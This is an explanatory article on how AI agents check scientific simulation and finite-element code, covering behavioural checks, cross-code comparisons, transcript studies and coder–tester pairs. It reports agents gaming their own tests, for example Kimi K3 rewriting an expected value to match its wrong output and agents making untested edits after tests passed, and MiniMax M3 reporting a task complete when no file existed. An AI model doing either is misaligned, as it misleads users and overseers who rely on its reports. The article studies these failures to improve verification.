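The request behind the nine demand errors was ambiguous. It stated that demand had doubled, but the supplied model already included the increase, and all nine attempts at this task doubled demand again.

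### Little's law and the busy operator

Some of the behavioural checks are simple, such as whether parts reach the end of the line and whether any disappear on the way. Another uses Little's law, a result from queueing theory:

L = λW

Here L is the average number of parts in the system, λ is the rate at which they arrive, and W is the average time each one stays. If 12 parts arrive per hour and each stays half an hour, the system holds 6 parts on average. Over a long run, the law holds for almost any system whose backlog doesn't keep growing, so a mismatch suggests the model loses parts or measures something incorrectly.

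A correct model can fail this check in a short run. If 10 parts arrive per hour and each stays for two hours, λW is 20. When the system starts empty, the number of parts climbs to 20 over the first two hours and then stays there, so the average over a four-hour run is only 15. Most of the 21 false alarms came from this kind of effect, in a task with a large queue of incoming parts.

A check based on Little's law also cannot detect a wrong time unit. If the agent reads minutes as hours, parts arrive 60 times more slowly and stay 60 times longer, so λW does not change. The check did flag one model with a wrong time unit, but only because the model's run was too short.

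Another check flags any worker or vehicle that the model records as busy while the station it serves is stopped. In the 15 models with operator errors, the agents had stopped two stations for the operator's break but had not stopped the operator. When the break interrupted a part, the operator stayed assigned to it, and the simulator counted the break as work. It therefore reported the operator's utilisation as 94% instead of 88%, although throughput and queue contents were correct. The check flagged all 15 of these models and no valid one.

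### Forty-five seeded defects

Together, the behavioural checks flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors (53%) and 21 of the 207 valid models (10%). The researchers finalized the checks before applying them but wrote them knowing how the agents had failed, so they call these results exploratory and treat 53% as an upper bound.

They also seeded 45 defects into correct models, which gives some idea of how the checks handle other mistakes.

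| Method | Seeded defects caught, of 45 |
|---|---|
| Build-and-run gate | 4 |
| Eight behavioural checks | 11 |
| Comparison with a reference model | 32 |

The four defects the gate caught were all missing connections that stopped a closed production line. Models with wrong routes, processing times, units or capacities still ran.

The gate or the reference comparison also caught every defect that the behavioural checks caught, so at least 9 of the 45 defects passed all three methods. Some of these may have been harmless. For example, increasing a buffer's capacity from three parts to four hardly changes a line in which the buffer is rarely full. If only the defects that the gate or the comparison caught count as real errors, the behavioural checks found about a third of them.

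### What the flags were worth

Only 16 of the 37 models flagged by the behavioural checks (43%) were wrong, so a user would have had good reason to doubt a flag. Withholding all the flagged models would still have cut the share of accepted models with silent errors from 12.7% (30 of 237) to 7.0% (14 of 200), but it would also have held back 21 valid models. By the earlier gate arithmetic, the agent would have to turn 57% of the flagged runs into correct reports to solve as many tasks as it did without the checks.

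The operator check alone would have done slightly better, leaving 15 silent errors among 222 accepted models (6.8%) and withholding no valid ones. The other seven checks caught one more error, by accident, and raised all the false alarms. The full set flagged only 1 of the 15 silent errors of the other four kinds (7%), a lower rate than among valid models, so passing the checks was no evidence that a model was free of those errors.

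The result may be less discouraging for agents that write a simulation from scratch. SimuLean's tested components already move and count the parts, so an agent using them has few opportunities to lose any. An agent that writes its own queue could easily lose parts, and a conservation check might catch the error.

Clearer instructions might also prevent some errors that a check would otherwise have to find. Opus attempted six of the tasks in SimPy, a Python library for discrete-event simulation, and all 18 of its models were valid, including the three for the operator task. The SimPy instructions described a busy operator as one working on a part, which nearly ruled out counting breaks as busy time. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira suggest giving operators their own break calendars in SimuLean, which would remove this source of error.

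In the remaining errors, the model was consistent but described the wrong factory, so only a comparison with the request could have exposed them. For some physics software, fixed code can make such a comparison. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) describes a check for MOOSE, a framework whose input files consist of objects that each add a fixed term to the equations. Code can therefore work out which equation a file encodes and compare it with the intended one. This still requires a correct statement of the intended equation, and no such equation exists for a request to double a factory's demand.

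### A disagreement that exposed an expert's error

Reference models take expert time to write and usually don't exist outside benchmarks. A user can instead have the system modelled a second time and check whether the two models agree. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira tried this with a real design for a robotised workshop that welds parts for jackets, which are steel foundations for offshore wind turbines. They wrote a specification of about 2,400 words from an existing expert-built model of the workshop in FlexSim, a commercial simulator. Opus then built three models of the workshop in SimPy and six in SimuLean, with nobody intervening in the models.

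The main result was the number of working days needed per jacket, which was 4.84 in the published model. The three SimPy models followed the specification literally and agreed closely with each other, but all gave about 6% more days than the published model. Because the gap appeared in all three, one agent's mistake could not explain it, and this prompted a stage-by-stage examination of the published model. The examination found a routing error that occupied a crane in the wrong part of the building while workers fitted short pipes onto a larger one.

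The researchers corrected the published model and the specification, and Opus built the workshop another nine times.

| Model | Working days per jacket |
|---|---|
| Published model, as first run | 4.84 |
| SimPy models, first specification | 5.11 to 5.14 |
| SimuLean models, first specification | 4.86 to 5.12 |
| Published model, corrected | 4.98 ± 0.06 |
| SimPy models, corrected specification | 5.00 |
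| SimuLean models, corrected specification | 4.96 to 5.00 |

Internal checks would probably not have revealed the problem, because the busy hours of the welder, the robot and the cutting station matched the original data in every model, including the faulty one. Agreement with the published value would also have been misleading. Before the correction, the SimuLean models closest to that value included ones whose agents had said they only approximated some of the rules.

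The published model and the agents' models were not fully independent, because the first author had helped to build the published model and also prepared the specification. The specification contained the faulty crane rule, so the agents' first models did too. Compared with the corrected model, the published one had been about 3% too fast and the SimPy models about 3% too slow. If the agents had reproduced the published model exactly, nobody would have seen a gap. The corrected specification also brought two other material-handling rules into line with the published model, so the crane rule may not account for the whole difference. The final agreement is close partly because of these revisions.

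The error changed the published result by 2.9%, which is within the 5% margin that the benchmark allowed for throughput. A direct comparison with a perfect reference model at that margin would therefore have accepted the faulty model.

### How physicists compare DFT codes

Physicists have compared programs on a much larger scale, without language models. *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids* (Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues, 2016) compared 15 DFT codes on crystals of 71 elements. Sixty-nine developers and expert users ran 18,602 calculations with 40 combinations of code and numerical method.

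For each crystal, they calculated how the energy changes as the crystal is squeezed or stretched. The lowest point of this curve gives the crystal's natural volume, and the curvature gives its stiffness. They lined up the lowest points of the curves from two methods, a and b, and measured the typical distance between them:

Δ(a, b) = √(average of [E_a(V) − E_b(V)]²)

E is the energy, V is the volume, and the average covers volumes within 6% of the equilibrium volume. Nobody knew the exact answer, so the researchers compared the methods in pairs, paying particular attention to codes that treat all electrons explicitly because these avoid the pseudopotential approximation.

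The all-electron codes agreed with each other to within 1 meV per atom, which is about how much good experimental measurements differ for copper, silver and gold. Recent pseudopotentials did about as well. A 1998 pseudopotential set for the code CASTEP differed from the all-electron codes by 6.5 meV on average, and its 2015 successor by 0.7 meV. Comparing the methods could therefore identify the weaker ones without a known answer.

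Bosoni, Beal and colleagues (2023), in *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations*, extended the work to 960 crystals. Two all-electron codes served as the reference, and their predicted volumes differed by less than 0.3% for all but five crystals. Nine pseudopotential methods varied much more. The team used the differences to improve several of these methods, for example by replacing the files for 14 elements in a library for Quantum ESPRESSO.

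Comparing implementations has also exposed errors by experts. In *Reproducibility of density functional approximations*, Lehtola and Marques (2023) report finding many incorrect formulas in recently published DFT approximations while checking them for Libxc, a shared software library.

These comparisons mostly test the programs, but agents more often make mistakes in choosing the inputs. Bosoni and colleagues made every code use the same physical approximation and several of the same numerical settings, because correct codes can disagree badly when these differ. For one hypothetical crystal of erbium, the energy curve has two minima at very different volumes. Which one is lower depends on the smearing, a setting for how gradually the program passes from filled to empty electron states.

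If an agent compares two codes and copies its settings from one to the other, both will share any mistake in those settings. If it chooses the settings separately, many disagreements may be false alarms. In *Reproducibility of high-throughput density-functional-theory calculations*, Lu, Li and Reimers (2025) found that differences between automated workflows affect the band gaps they produce. They recommend sampling electron states finely enough and calculating properties on structures optimised by the same procedure.

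Codes that use the same physical approximation also share its error. All 40 methods in the 2016 study used the PBE approximation. Codes using the approximation from the earlier zinc oxide example could all give the same wrong band gap. *Reproducibility of Hybrid Density Functional Calculations for Equation-of-State Properties and Band Gaps* (2022) points out that agreement under one approximation doesn't guarantee agreement under another.

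Two methods that work differently share fewer errors. *Beam Tracking I & II* (2026), a set of lectures on particle accelerators, describes one program that follows many simulated particles and another that solves much of the problem analytically. The two programs agreed on when a beam in the Large Hadron Collider loses the natural damping that keeps it stable. The lectures warn that two such programs may still contain the same systematic error.

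### Comparisons that agents run themselves

Agents sometimes compare methods on small problems without being told to. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), researchers gave agents mathematical tools that returned corrupted results, then recorded how the agents checked them. Some repeated the same calculation. Others used a different method. When Claude Haiku received only the root 8 for x² − 11x + 24 = 0, it factored the expression, found the missing root 3 and confirmed both by substitution. Repeating a calculation can expose a corrupted reply, but an agent that has set up the wrong equation will get the same wrong answer again.

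No published agent system appears to solve a scientific problem by two different methods, compare the answers automatically and report how often the comparison was right. The closest example compares two versions of the same method. *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an agent that translated NICAM, an atmosphere model, from Fortran to C++. Before the agent translated each routine, the researchers saved the Fortran version's inputs and outputs. Tests then ran the new routine on the same inputs and usually required its outputs to match the saved ones to about one part in 10¹³.

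The physics routines passed these tests individually, but a run of the assembled model revealed a systematic error in the infrared radiation reaching the ground. Over longer runs, tiny numerical differences grow until individual simulations no longer match, so the researchers compared statistics from groups of runs whose starting temperatures differed by at most 10⁻¹⁰ °C. They made this comparison outside the agent's loop. All these comparisons can find translation errors, but they cannot detect errors in the Fortran version's physics, because a faithful translation would reproduce them and pass.

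Much of the software needed to compare methods already exists. Bosoni and colleagues used fixed workflows that chose settings for each code, started the calculations and recovered from common crashes. An agent could call similar workflows.

The cost of a second answer depends on the field. In the welding workshop, a SimPy run on the first specification took about 14 minutes and cost about $2, while a SimuLean run took about 100 minutes and cost $39. Adding a SimPy model raised the cost by only about 6%. In DFT and fluid dynamics, the solver's computing time can cost far more than the agent's tokens, and the more trustworthy method is often slower. Someone must also investigate each disagreement between the answers, which in the workshop meant going through an expert's model stage by stage.

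Independence is harder to achieve. In the factory benchmark, the operator error occurred in 15 of 18 SimuLean attempts at the task, so a majority vote among those models would probably have chosen the wrong utilisation. The error disappeared after the move to SimPy, although the clearer definition may have been the reason. In the ambiguous demand task, Opus and Sonnet made the same mistake in all nine attempts, so comparing any two of their models would have confirmed the wrong answer.

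## What agent transcripts show about checks that passed wrong results

People designed the checks in the factory and DFT studies, but an agent working by itself usually decides what to check and writes the check. Its transcript records its messages, the commands it ran and the output it received. A reader who already knows that a result is wrong can find out how it passed the checks by looking up what the agent tested, what the test returned and what the agent did next.

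Reading transcripts works well for explaining a single failure. It is weaker for measuring how much a check helps, because researchers observe the run without changing it. Even if an agent skipped a test that would have found its error, it might have run the test and still failed to fix the error. Transcripts are also long, so researchers usually have language models assign most of the labels. A study that reads only failed runs can't show whether successful runs were different. For example, if 70% of failed runs relied on a weak kind of check, the same might be true of successful runs.

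### 249 wrong finite-element programs

The finite-element study by Hamdi and colleagues has all these limits, but it is unusually detailed. Each of its 17 tasks asks for one Python function. The simplest functions update the stress in a metal bar that has begun to deform permanently. Others divide a disc into triangles, compute the bending of a thin plate, or simulate the vibrations of a solid block. The specification fixes the equations, the array shapes and the numbering of the mesh points. Some tasks come in easier and harder versions, depending on how many helper functions the researchers supply. A grader runs the function on preset inputs and compares the output with a reference program's.

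Six models attempted every task five times in each of two scaffolds. SimpleAgent, which the researchers built, lets a model run Python code and submit an answer. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, also offers file editing, a terminal and web access. Of the 1,020 runs, 677 ended with a correct program, 249 with a wrong one and 94 without a submission, so about 27% of the submitted programs were wrong.

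The agent did some verification in all 249 failures. This was partly because of the scaffold, SimpleAgent, which prompted agents to write and run tests and blocked submission until there had been at least one execution.

The researchers read more than 20 transcripts and sorted what went wrong into six categories, which can overlap. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each labelled all 249 transcripts independently. Their labels matched exactly for 104 transcripts, and GPT-6 Astra decided the labels for the other 145. Agreement, corrected for chance, was lowest on loose assertions, inadequate coverage and generic checks, and the last two are also the most common labels.

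### Tests that could not see the error

The judges found inadequate coverage in 182 cases (73.1%). In one, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a solver for the vibrations of a three-dimensional solid and tested it only on a unit cube aligned with the coordinate axes. The tests passed, but the solver failed on a mesh with distorted elements.

A cube is a poor test because it can hide a mistake in the Jacobian, the matrix a finite-element program uses to map its calculations from a standard element to the real one. For a cube lined up with the axes, the Jacobian is diagonal and so equals its transpose, which means a program that transposes it by mistake still gets the right answer. On a distorted element, the same mistake changes the result.

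The judges saw the reference program and the grader's results, so they could easily name a test that the agent should have run. Any wrong program that passes its own tests would fail some other test, so the coverage label adds little information beyond the fact that the program was wrong.

Generic consistency checks were the next most common category, at 175 cases (70.3%), and they better explain why wrong results passed. In these cases, the agent treated a general property as proof that its numbers were right. On the same vibration task, GLM-5.2 confirmed that its stiffness matrix was symmetric, that moving the whole body without deforming it gave the expected response, and that the Jacobian's determinant was correct for a unit cube. Its solver also failed on the distorted mesh.

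The symmetry check shows why this happens. A program builds the stiffness matrix K by adding up contributions of the form

K = BᵀDB

where B converts the movements of the mesh points into strains and D describes the material. If D is symmetric, the product is symmetric whatever numbers B contains. An agent that gets B wrong will therefore still pass. Like the force balance on the steel bar, symmetry is a property of every correct answer and of many wrong ones.

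Both labels apply to 137 cases, so at least one applies to 220 of the 249 (88%). In these runs, the agent typically tried a narrow set of inputs and then checked the output too loosely.

In 71 cases (28.5%), the tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the code. Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in one of the metal-bar tasks and used the same reading to calculate the expected stresses in its tests. All its tests passed, but the program failed four of the grader's five checks.

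Consider a hypothetical metal with a stiffness of 200 GPa and a hardening value of 50 GPa. Engineers can measure hardening against permanent strain alone or against total strain. If the 50 GPa was measured against permanent strain, stress rises by 40 GPa per unit of total strain. An agent that takes 50 GPa as the slope against total strain therefore makes the metal harden 25% too fast. A test based on the same misreading will confirm the wrong curve, however tight its tolerance.

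Assertions were too loose in 11 cases (4.4%). In one, GPT-5.6 Luna compared its computed displacement with the expected one but allowed an absolute difference larger than the expected displacement. If the correct displacement is 10⁻⁷ m, for example, and the test accepts anything within 10⁻⁶ m of it, a program that always returns zero passes, and so does one that returns ten times the correct value. A tolerance of 1% of the expected value would reject both. Luna's solver failed all six of the grader's checks.

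### Tests that the agent overruled or skipped

In the remaining categories, the agent had a useful test or could easily have run one. In 30 cases (12.0%), it changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program. On another metal-bar task, Kimi K3 had worked out the correct expected stress, but its program gave a different value. Kimi K3 replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched the wrong output instead of correcting the program. The program failed three of the grader's five checks.

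Similarly, some command-line agents in *Finding the Right Fit* saw a discrepancy and blamed their own test. Blaming the test is sometimes reasonable, because agents' tests are often wrong, as the test-writing results below show. But an agent that changes either the test or what it checks, whichever is easier, is no longer using the test as evidence.

Of the 15 untested late edits (6.0%), 14 occurred in the SimpleAgent scaffold, which required the latest execution to finish without an error but didn't check that the submitted program was the one the agent had run. In one of these cases, after its tests passed, GPT-5.6 Luna changed how its program updated the permanent strain. The new version produced a negative accumulated strain, which is impossible because that quantity starts at zero and can only grow. A scaffold could easily prevent this kind of failure by submitting the exact file that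 passed the tests.

The mix of failures differs between models.

| Model | Wrong submissions | Inadequate coverage | Error shared by test and code | Test altered to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 10 (53%) | 7 (37%) | 1 (5%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 16 (62%) | 7 (27%) | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 37 | 25 (68%) | 16 (43%) | 10 (27%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 | 29 (73%) | 13 (33%) | 6 (15%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59 | 43 (73%) | 17 (29%) | 9 (15%) |
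| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68 | 59 (87%) | 11 (16%) | 4 (6%) |

Opus 5 submitted the fewest wrong programs, and the judges attributed a smaller share of them to poor test coverage than they did for any other model. As models get better at testing more cases, a larger share of the remaining wrong programs may come from misreadings shared by the test and the code. The counts are too small to be confident about this, and Kimi K3 doesn't fit the pattern neatly.

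### Good programmers are not always good testers

The same study measured test writing separately. Fifteen models each got five attempts per task to write tests in a single response, without running any code. To succeed, a test had to accept the reference program and reject the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, at 82.6%. GPT-5.6 Luna came third at 74.3%, although it wrote a correct program in only 54.1% of its single-response attempts. Claude Fable 5.1, the best of the 15 at writing the programs, succeeded with 49.9% of its tests.

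On individual tasks, the two skills are only loosely connected. In one task, the models had to program the shape functions of a triangular plate element, the formulas that fill in values between mesh points. Only 4 of 75 attempts across all the models produced a correct program, yet all the tests from seven of the models were successful. This is presumably because shape functions obey simple identities that a test can check without the full formulas.

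The plate-bending task with every helper function supplied gave the opposite result. Fourteen of the 15 models wrote a correct program in all five attempts, but nine wrote no successful tests. Even for GPT-6 Astra, only 75% of tests succeeded.

The prompt specified which behaviour each test should check, so this track measures whether a model can build a check but not whether it would choose the right one. The published score also doesn't separate false alarms from missed faults.

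If the model had been able to run its tests, it might also have fixed some of them. Hamdi and colleagues later tried a separate tester agent that cannot see the program's source code, but they did so because of the analysis of the 249 failures, not these scores.

### Evidence on the screen

Other transcripts come from agents that operate scientific programs as a person would. In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), 12 models attempted 146 tasks in programs for chemistry, medical imaging, mapping, simulation and other fields, using screenshots, a mouse, a keyboard and a terminal. Most failures were easy to notice. Of 1,100 classified runs that did not earn full credit, 667 produced no answer file, 33 produced an invalid one and 400 produced one with wrong content. But the detailed case studies include checks that failed in familiar ways.

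One task was to align a radar image with an optical image of the same ground. Claude Fable 5.1 marked four matching points, fitted the alignment to them and checked the remaining error, which averaged about 2.8 pixels at those points. The error at 104 independent points was 216 pixels.

The check was almost certain to pass. For example, an alignment that can shift, rotate, stretch and shear an image has six adjustable numbers, and four points give only eight coordinates to match, so the fit can be close at those points and far off everywhere else. Testing the alignment on a few points left out of the fit would have been fairer, although a wrong match at those points could still have misled the agent.

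In a chemistry task, Claude Opus 5 had to reconstruct a large ring-shaped molecule from a drawing. It got the atoms and bonds right but misread the three-dimensional arrangement at some of them. It then checked its structure by converting it to another file format and back, and by recomputing the formula and a standard identifier, but each conversion preserved the mistake. The same model succeeded on a task with 17 related drug molecules, where it enlarged the source drawing to settle particular doubts and checked its reading against the table's footnotes. One success and one failure on different molecules don't prove that the checks caused the different outcomes, but only the checks against the source could have caught a misreading.

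Agents also overlooked evidence that was already on screen. In QuPath, a program for analysing microscope slides, Opus 5 needed an extension that wasn't installed, so it guessed which folder to use and copied the extension file there. At step 19 it opened the menu where the new command should have appeared, but the command wasn't there. It kept restarting QuPath and repeating the installation for another 79 steps, until it ran out of steps without producing an output file. GPT-6 Astra dropped the extension file onto the QuPath window, confirmed that the command had appeared and finished the task in 31 steps.

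While measuring a speech recording, MiniMax M3 accidentally opened a code editor, which stayed in the screenshots for 27 steps. During those steps, its messages described labelling the recording, opening a save dialog and saving the file. It then reported the task complete, although no file existed. A fixed script that checked for the file could have caught this error.

In the mapping runs that included any verification at all, agents mostly confirmed that a file existed and had the expected structure. Eight runs delivered outlines of the buildings in an aerial image, and none checked whether it had found all 12 buildings. By contrast, all seven runs that successfully calculated vegetation statistics read back the contents of their results table before stopping. One failed run on that task stopped after five steps with an empty table. The benchmark ran each model only once per task, so these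 cases are examples and can't be used to estimate how often agents behave this way.

### From the first solution to the repair

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) report rates in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* and include successful runs. They studied ten models on 89 general computing tasks that agents solve by typing commands, such as completing a mathematical proof in a proof-checking program. Each model attempted every task three times.

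Three language models read each transcript and recorded where the agent first had a complete solution, whether it then checked that solution, and what the check revealed. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh machine and ran the official grader. The grader is fixed code, so grading relied on the models' judgement only to locate the first solution. On 20 transcripts that people had reviewed, the three models got all the labels right 77% to 87% of the time.

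Agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of runs. The scaffold's basic prompt didn't ask for this, so the habit seems to come from the models. The checks flagged 61.4% of wrong solutions and passed 90.3% of correct ones. Flagged solutions were wrong 92.7% of the time, but those that passed were correct only 51.5% of the time. Passing a check multiplied the odds of an error by about 0.43. That is much better than the near-useless 0.99 in SCIRIGOR, but far too weak to offset the 68% of solutions that were wrong before checking.

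The same starting point makes the error signals look more reliable. If 5% of first solutions had been wrong, only about a quarter of the signals would have been right, according to the earlier gate calculation.

Agents repaired 49.4% of the errors that their checks had correctly flagged. Combining the published rates shows a large difference between models that the averages obscure. The last three columns show what happened to every 100 wrong first solutions.

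| Model | Tasks solved in the end | Not flagged at first | Flagged, not repaired | Flagged and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% | 30 | 53 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46% | 34 | 44 | 22 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57% | 37 | 29 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77% | 51 | 16 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 42 | 17 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 50 | 12 | 37 |
| GLM-5.2 | 79% | 46 | 13 | 41 |

The stronger models flagged a smaller share of their errors but repaired more of the ones they flagged. They probably weren't worse at checking, because their remaining mistakes are harder to find. A weak model's first solution often fails in an obvious way, such as by not compiling.

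The agent sometimes corrected errors that the first round of checks had missed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy rose by 36.5 percentage points between its first and final solutions, but repairs of errors that the first checks flagged account for only about 20 of those points. Most of the rest must have come from the agent later correcting wrong solutions that had passed those checks.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether models can learn to do better. They had a small model produce a first solution, then had GLM-5.2 check and repair it. They then trained the small model only on GLM-5.2's part of the successful runs. Three Qwen3.5 models trained this way gained 10 to 17 points on the benchmark, compared with 1 to 9 points when trained on GLM-5.2's complete runs of the same tasks. This experiment provides evidence that transcripts alone cannot give that the stage after the first solution matters.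 However, the first solutions also improved, and the training taught checking and repairing together, so the experiment doesn't show which of these was holding the models back.

### Starting, choosing or acting

The finite-element and terminal studies both found that failing to start a check is seldom the reason agents fail, so a prompt that only tells an agent to verify its work can do little to improve results.

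Among the other weaknesses, the main one shifts from failing to repair errors to failing to find them as models get stronger. In roughly 64% of Qwen3.5-9B's failed runs, the model flagged an error at first but didn't repair it. For GPT-5.5 the share is about 29%, and most of its remaining failures began with an error that the first checks missed.

The finite-element results support the same conclusion, but less strongly than the counts suggest. The agent mishandled a test or its result, by altering the test or leaving a late edit untested, in at most 45 of the 249 cases (18%), whereas 220 cases had narrow or generic checks. But the sample includes only programs that an agent chose to submit. An agent that knew about an error it couldn't fix would often have kept trying until it ran out of tokens, and the analysis excludes the 91 runs that ended that way.

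Poor checks probably account for an even larger share of the problem when errors in scientific software are silent than they do in the terminal study. That study counts an error as detected if the compiler reports it or if the output contradicts the task, even when the agent didn't notice the contradiction. Its 61% detection rate therefore includes many errors that the software reported and some that the agent overlooked. When a solver finishes with the wrong material, the agent can't begin a repair until it has chosen a check that reveals the error.

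It is still unclear whether agents fail to think of such a check or fail to write it correctly. The test-writing track suggests that writing tests is hard even when someone else has chosen what to test. Hamdi and colleagues propose giving some agents ready-made verification tools and comparing them with agents that have none. If agents with the tools still don't use the right ones, the problem is choosing which check to run.

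## Experiments with separate critic, judge and tester agents

An agent that writes both a program and its tests can make the same mistake in both, as some of the finite-element agents did. Many developers therefore use a second agent to do the checking. Foam-Agent's reviewer is one example, but it mainly reads the logs of failed runs. Other systems use a second agent to examine plans, programs and results that show no sign of failure.

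A second agent that reads only the original request doesn't inherit the first agent's early decisions, and a different model may be less likely to misread a sentence that the first agent misread. Separating the agents also makes it harder to pass a test by changing it to suit the program. When a test fails, a tester that cannot edit the program must report the failure or change its own test. The scaffold can also require the tester's approval for every result by letting only the tester submit.

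But a second agent cannot supply knowledge that both agents lack, or information missing from the request. For example, Opus and Sonnet both misread the demand in the factory task, so they would probably have approved each other's models.

### A coder and a tester for finite-element programs

Hamdi and colleagues tried this separation after analysing how agents' own tests had failed. They paired Claude Fable 5.1 with GPT-6 Astra on the same 17 tasks, five times each, and then swapped the roles. Both agents read the specification but kept separate conversation histories. The coder could run its code at most three times before handing over a candidate.

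The tester received the candidate program in compiled form, so it could run the program but not read the source. It wrote tests from the specification, and the scaffold reran them on every new version. The coder got written feedback and the names of the failed tests, but not the tests themselves. Only the tester could approve a submission, and only when all its tests passed. This rule also prevented the untested late edits seen in the earlier experiments.

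Pass^3 was 88.8% with Astra as coder and Fable as tester, and 84.7% with the roles swapped. When each model answered in a single response without running any code, Astra reached 68.8% and Fable 79.4%.

The results for individual tasks show where the gains came from. The table gives the number of correct programs.

| Task | Astra alone | Astra codes, Fable tests | Fable alone | Fable codes, Astra tests |
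|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape functions of a plate element, of 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Plate bending without helper functions, of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rubber-like material, two versions, of 10 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Separating surfaces, three versions, of 15 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Vibrating bar, of 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Other nine tasks, of 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Total, of 85 | 70 | 79 | 74 | 75 |

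Astra made eight of its 15 errors on the rubber and surface tasks, which it could already solve some of the time. All eight disappeared when it worked with Fable. The plate tasks hardly improved.

When Fable wrote the code and Astra tested it, the pair produced only one more correct program than Fable alone. Pass^3 still rose by about five points because the failures were concentrated in fewer tasks. Pass^3 rises a lot when a task goes from three successes in five runs to five, but it doesn't fall when another task drops from two successes to one, because a task with fewer than three successes already scores zero.

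All 170 trials ended with an approved program, and 16 of those programs were wrong. Fifteen of the wrong programs were among the 20 that the testers approved for the two plate tasks, so a user would have had little reason to trust an approval on those tasks. In the plate-bending task, Astra approved five wrong programs by Fable, although Astra had solved the task itself in three of five single responses.

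Limited skill at writing tests doesn't fully explain these approvals. In the separate test-writing experiment, all of Fable's and Astra's tests for the plate element's shape functions succeeded, but the prompt specified what to test. As testers, the models had to choose the tests themselves and deal with whatever errors the coder made.

### Two corrections to one program

In one run, Fable had to compute the deformation of a rubber-like material without any helper functions. Its first program matched an exact solution for uniform deformation to within about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Astra then tried other loads and meshes, and the program failed seven of Astra's 15 tests.

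Astra's feedback led Fable to correct the tangent, a matrix that describes how the internal forces change when the mesh points move. The solver uses it to calculate how to adjust the displacements, so an error in it can prevent convergence. After the correction, four tests still failed.

Astra then moved every boundary point by the same amount. A correct program moves every interior point by that amount too, but Fable's program put an interior point in the wrong place. Fable traced the fault to the derivative of a shape function.

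This test works because the shape functions of an element add up to 1 everywhere, so their derivatives must add up to zero. At the centre of a standard four-cornered element, for example, the derivatives in one direction are −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25. If a sign error turns one of the negative values positive, the sum becomes 0.5. Moving every corner by 0.1 then produces a false stretch of 5%. A test on a mesh with no interior points could miss this error, because the boundary conditions would fix every displacement.

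Fable's third version passed all 27 tests that Astra had accumulated, and then passed the independent grader. Astra had removed none of its tests. The decisive test was a generic consistency check, like those that many wrong programs had passed in the earlier experiments. Such a check catches an error only if the error violates the property it tests, and Astra had combined it with many others.

### The missing single agent

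The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tester, because the coder could also run and revise its program, while the single-response models could not. Hamdi and colleagues didn't run Astra or Fable as a single agent with the same tools and budget.

Hamdi and colleagues also tested six other models in SimpleAgent, where one agent could run and revise its own code. Pass^3 rose by between 11 and 39 points for four of the models and fell slightly for two. Compared with the coder working alone, the paired agents gained 20 points with Astra as coder and 5 with Fable. Running the code could account for gains of that size without a second agent. Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and recommend a comparison at equal computing budget.

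### The Judge Agent's conditions and gates

Yang's Judge Agent starts earlier, by checking the plan for a solver before the solver is written. A Plan Agent turns the user's request into a file that states the domain, equations, boundary conditions, initial conditions, desired output and tolerance. The Judge Agent checks this file, and an Execute Agent then writes and runs the solver. If the plan fails a check, the system redesigns it up to three times.

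Besides a complete statement of the problem, Yang requires three mathematical conditions. First, the problem must be well-posed, meaning that a solution exists, is unique and changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Predicting how heat will spread through a wall is well-posed, but working out yesterday's temperatures from today's is not, because tiny measurement errors can change the answer greatly. Second, the numerical method must converge as the mesh becomes finer. Third, the system must be able to compute an upper limit on the error and show that this limit is within the user's tolerance.

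For a calculation with several steps, the limit has the form

total error ≤ L₁ε₁ + L₂ε₂ + …

where ε is the numerical error made in a step and L is the most that later steps can magnify it. If the first step has an error of 0.001 that the second can magnify 20 times, and the second adds an error of 0.005, the total is at most 0.025.

The limit becomes useless near a bifurcation, a point where a problem gains several solutions. For example, a straight strut pressed at both ends can bend to either side once the load reaches a critical value. Near that value, L grows roughly as a power of 1/d, where d is the distance between the load and the critical load. If the power is 1, a load ten times closer to the critical load makes the limit ten times larger.

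The Judge Agent applies five gates before the run. Yang removed them one at a time on 72 tasks from outside scientists.

| Gate removed | What the gate checks | Tasks solved, of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 64 |
| Well-posedness | Stable solution and suitable time step | 50 |
| Boundary and initial conditions | Completeness and consistency | 56 |
| Dimensions | Agreement of units | 60 |
| Classification | Correct type of problem | 62 |
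| Cost | Enough computing power for the required resolution | 64 |
| All five, and the audit after the run | | 38 |

The losses from removing single gates add up to 28 tasks, close to the 26 lost when everything is removed. If the figures are reliable, the gates mostly catch different errors. Removing only the audit after the run, which checks properties such as conservation and symmetry, left the number of solved tasks unchanged but let through six more solutions with unphysical features.

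### How far the Judge Agent's results can be trusted

For the test on outside tasks, twelve scientists with no connection to the company each supplied six problems they had already solved, and an independent coordinator collected all 72 before Yang's system ran any. The system solved 89% with the Judge Agent and 53% without it. The difference was largest on the hardest tasks, where the system solved 19 of 24 with the Judge Agent and 7 without it.

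With the Judge Agent, the 72 tasks ended in 64 correct answers, 5 rejections, 2 out-of-memory failures and 1 wrong answer. Without it, 34 tasks failed. On these figures, the Judge Agent increased the number of solved tasks and prevented most of the wrong answers, because the system repaired many of the plans that the gates rejected. Tasks that succeeded cleanly needed 1.4 redesigns on average, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts. A fair control would allow the same number of redesigns without the gates.

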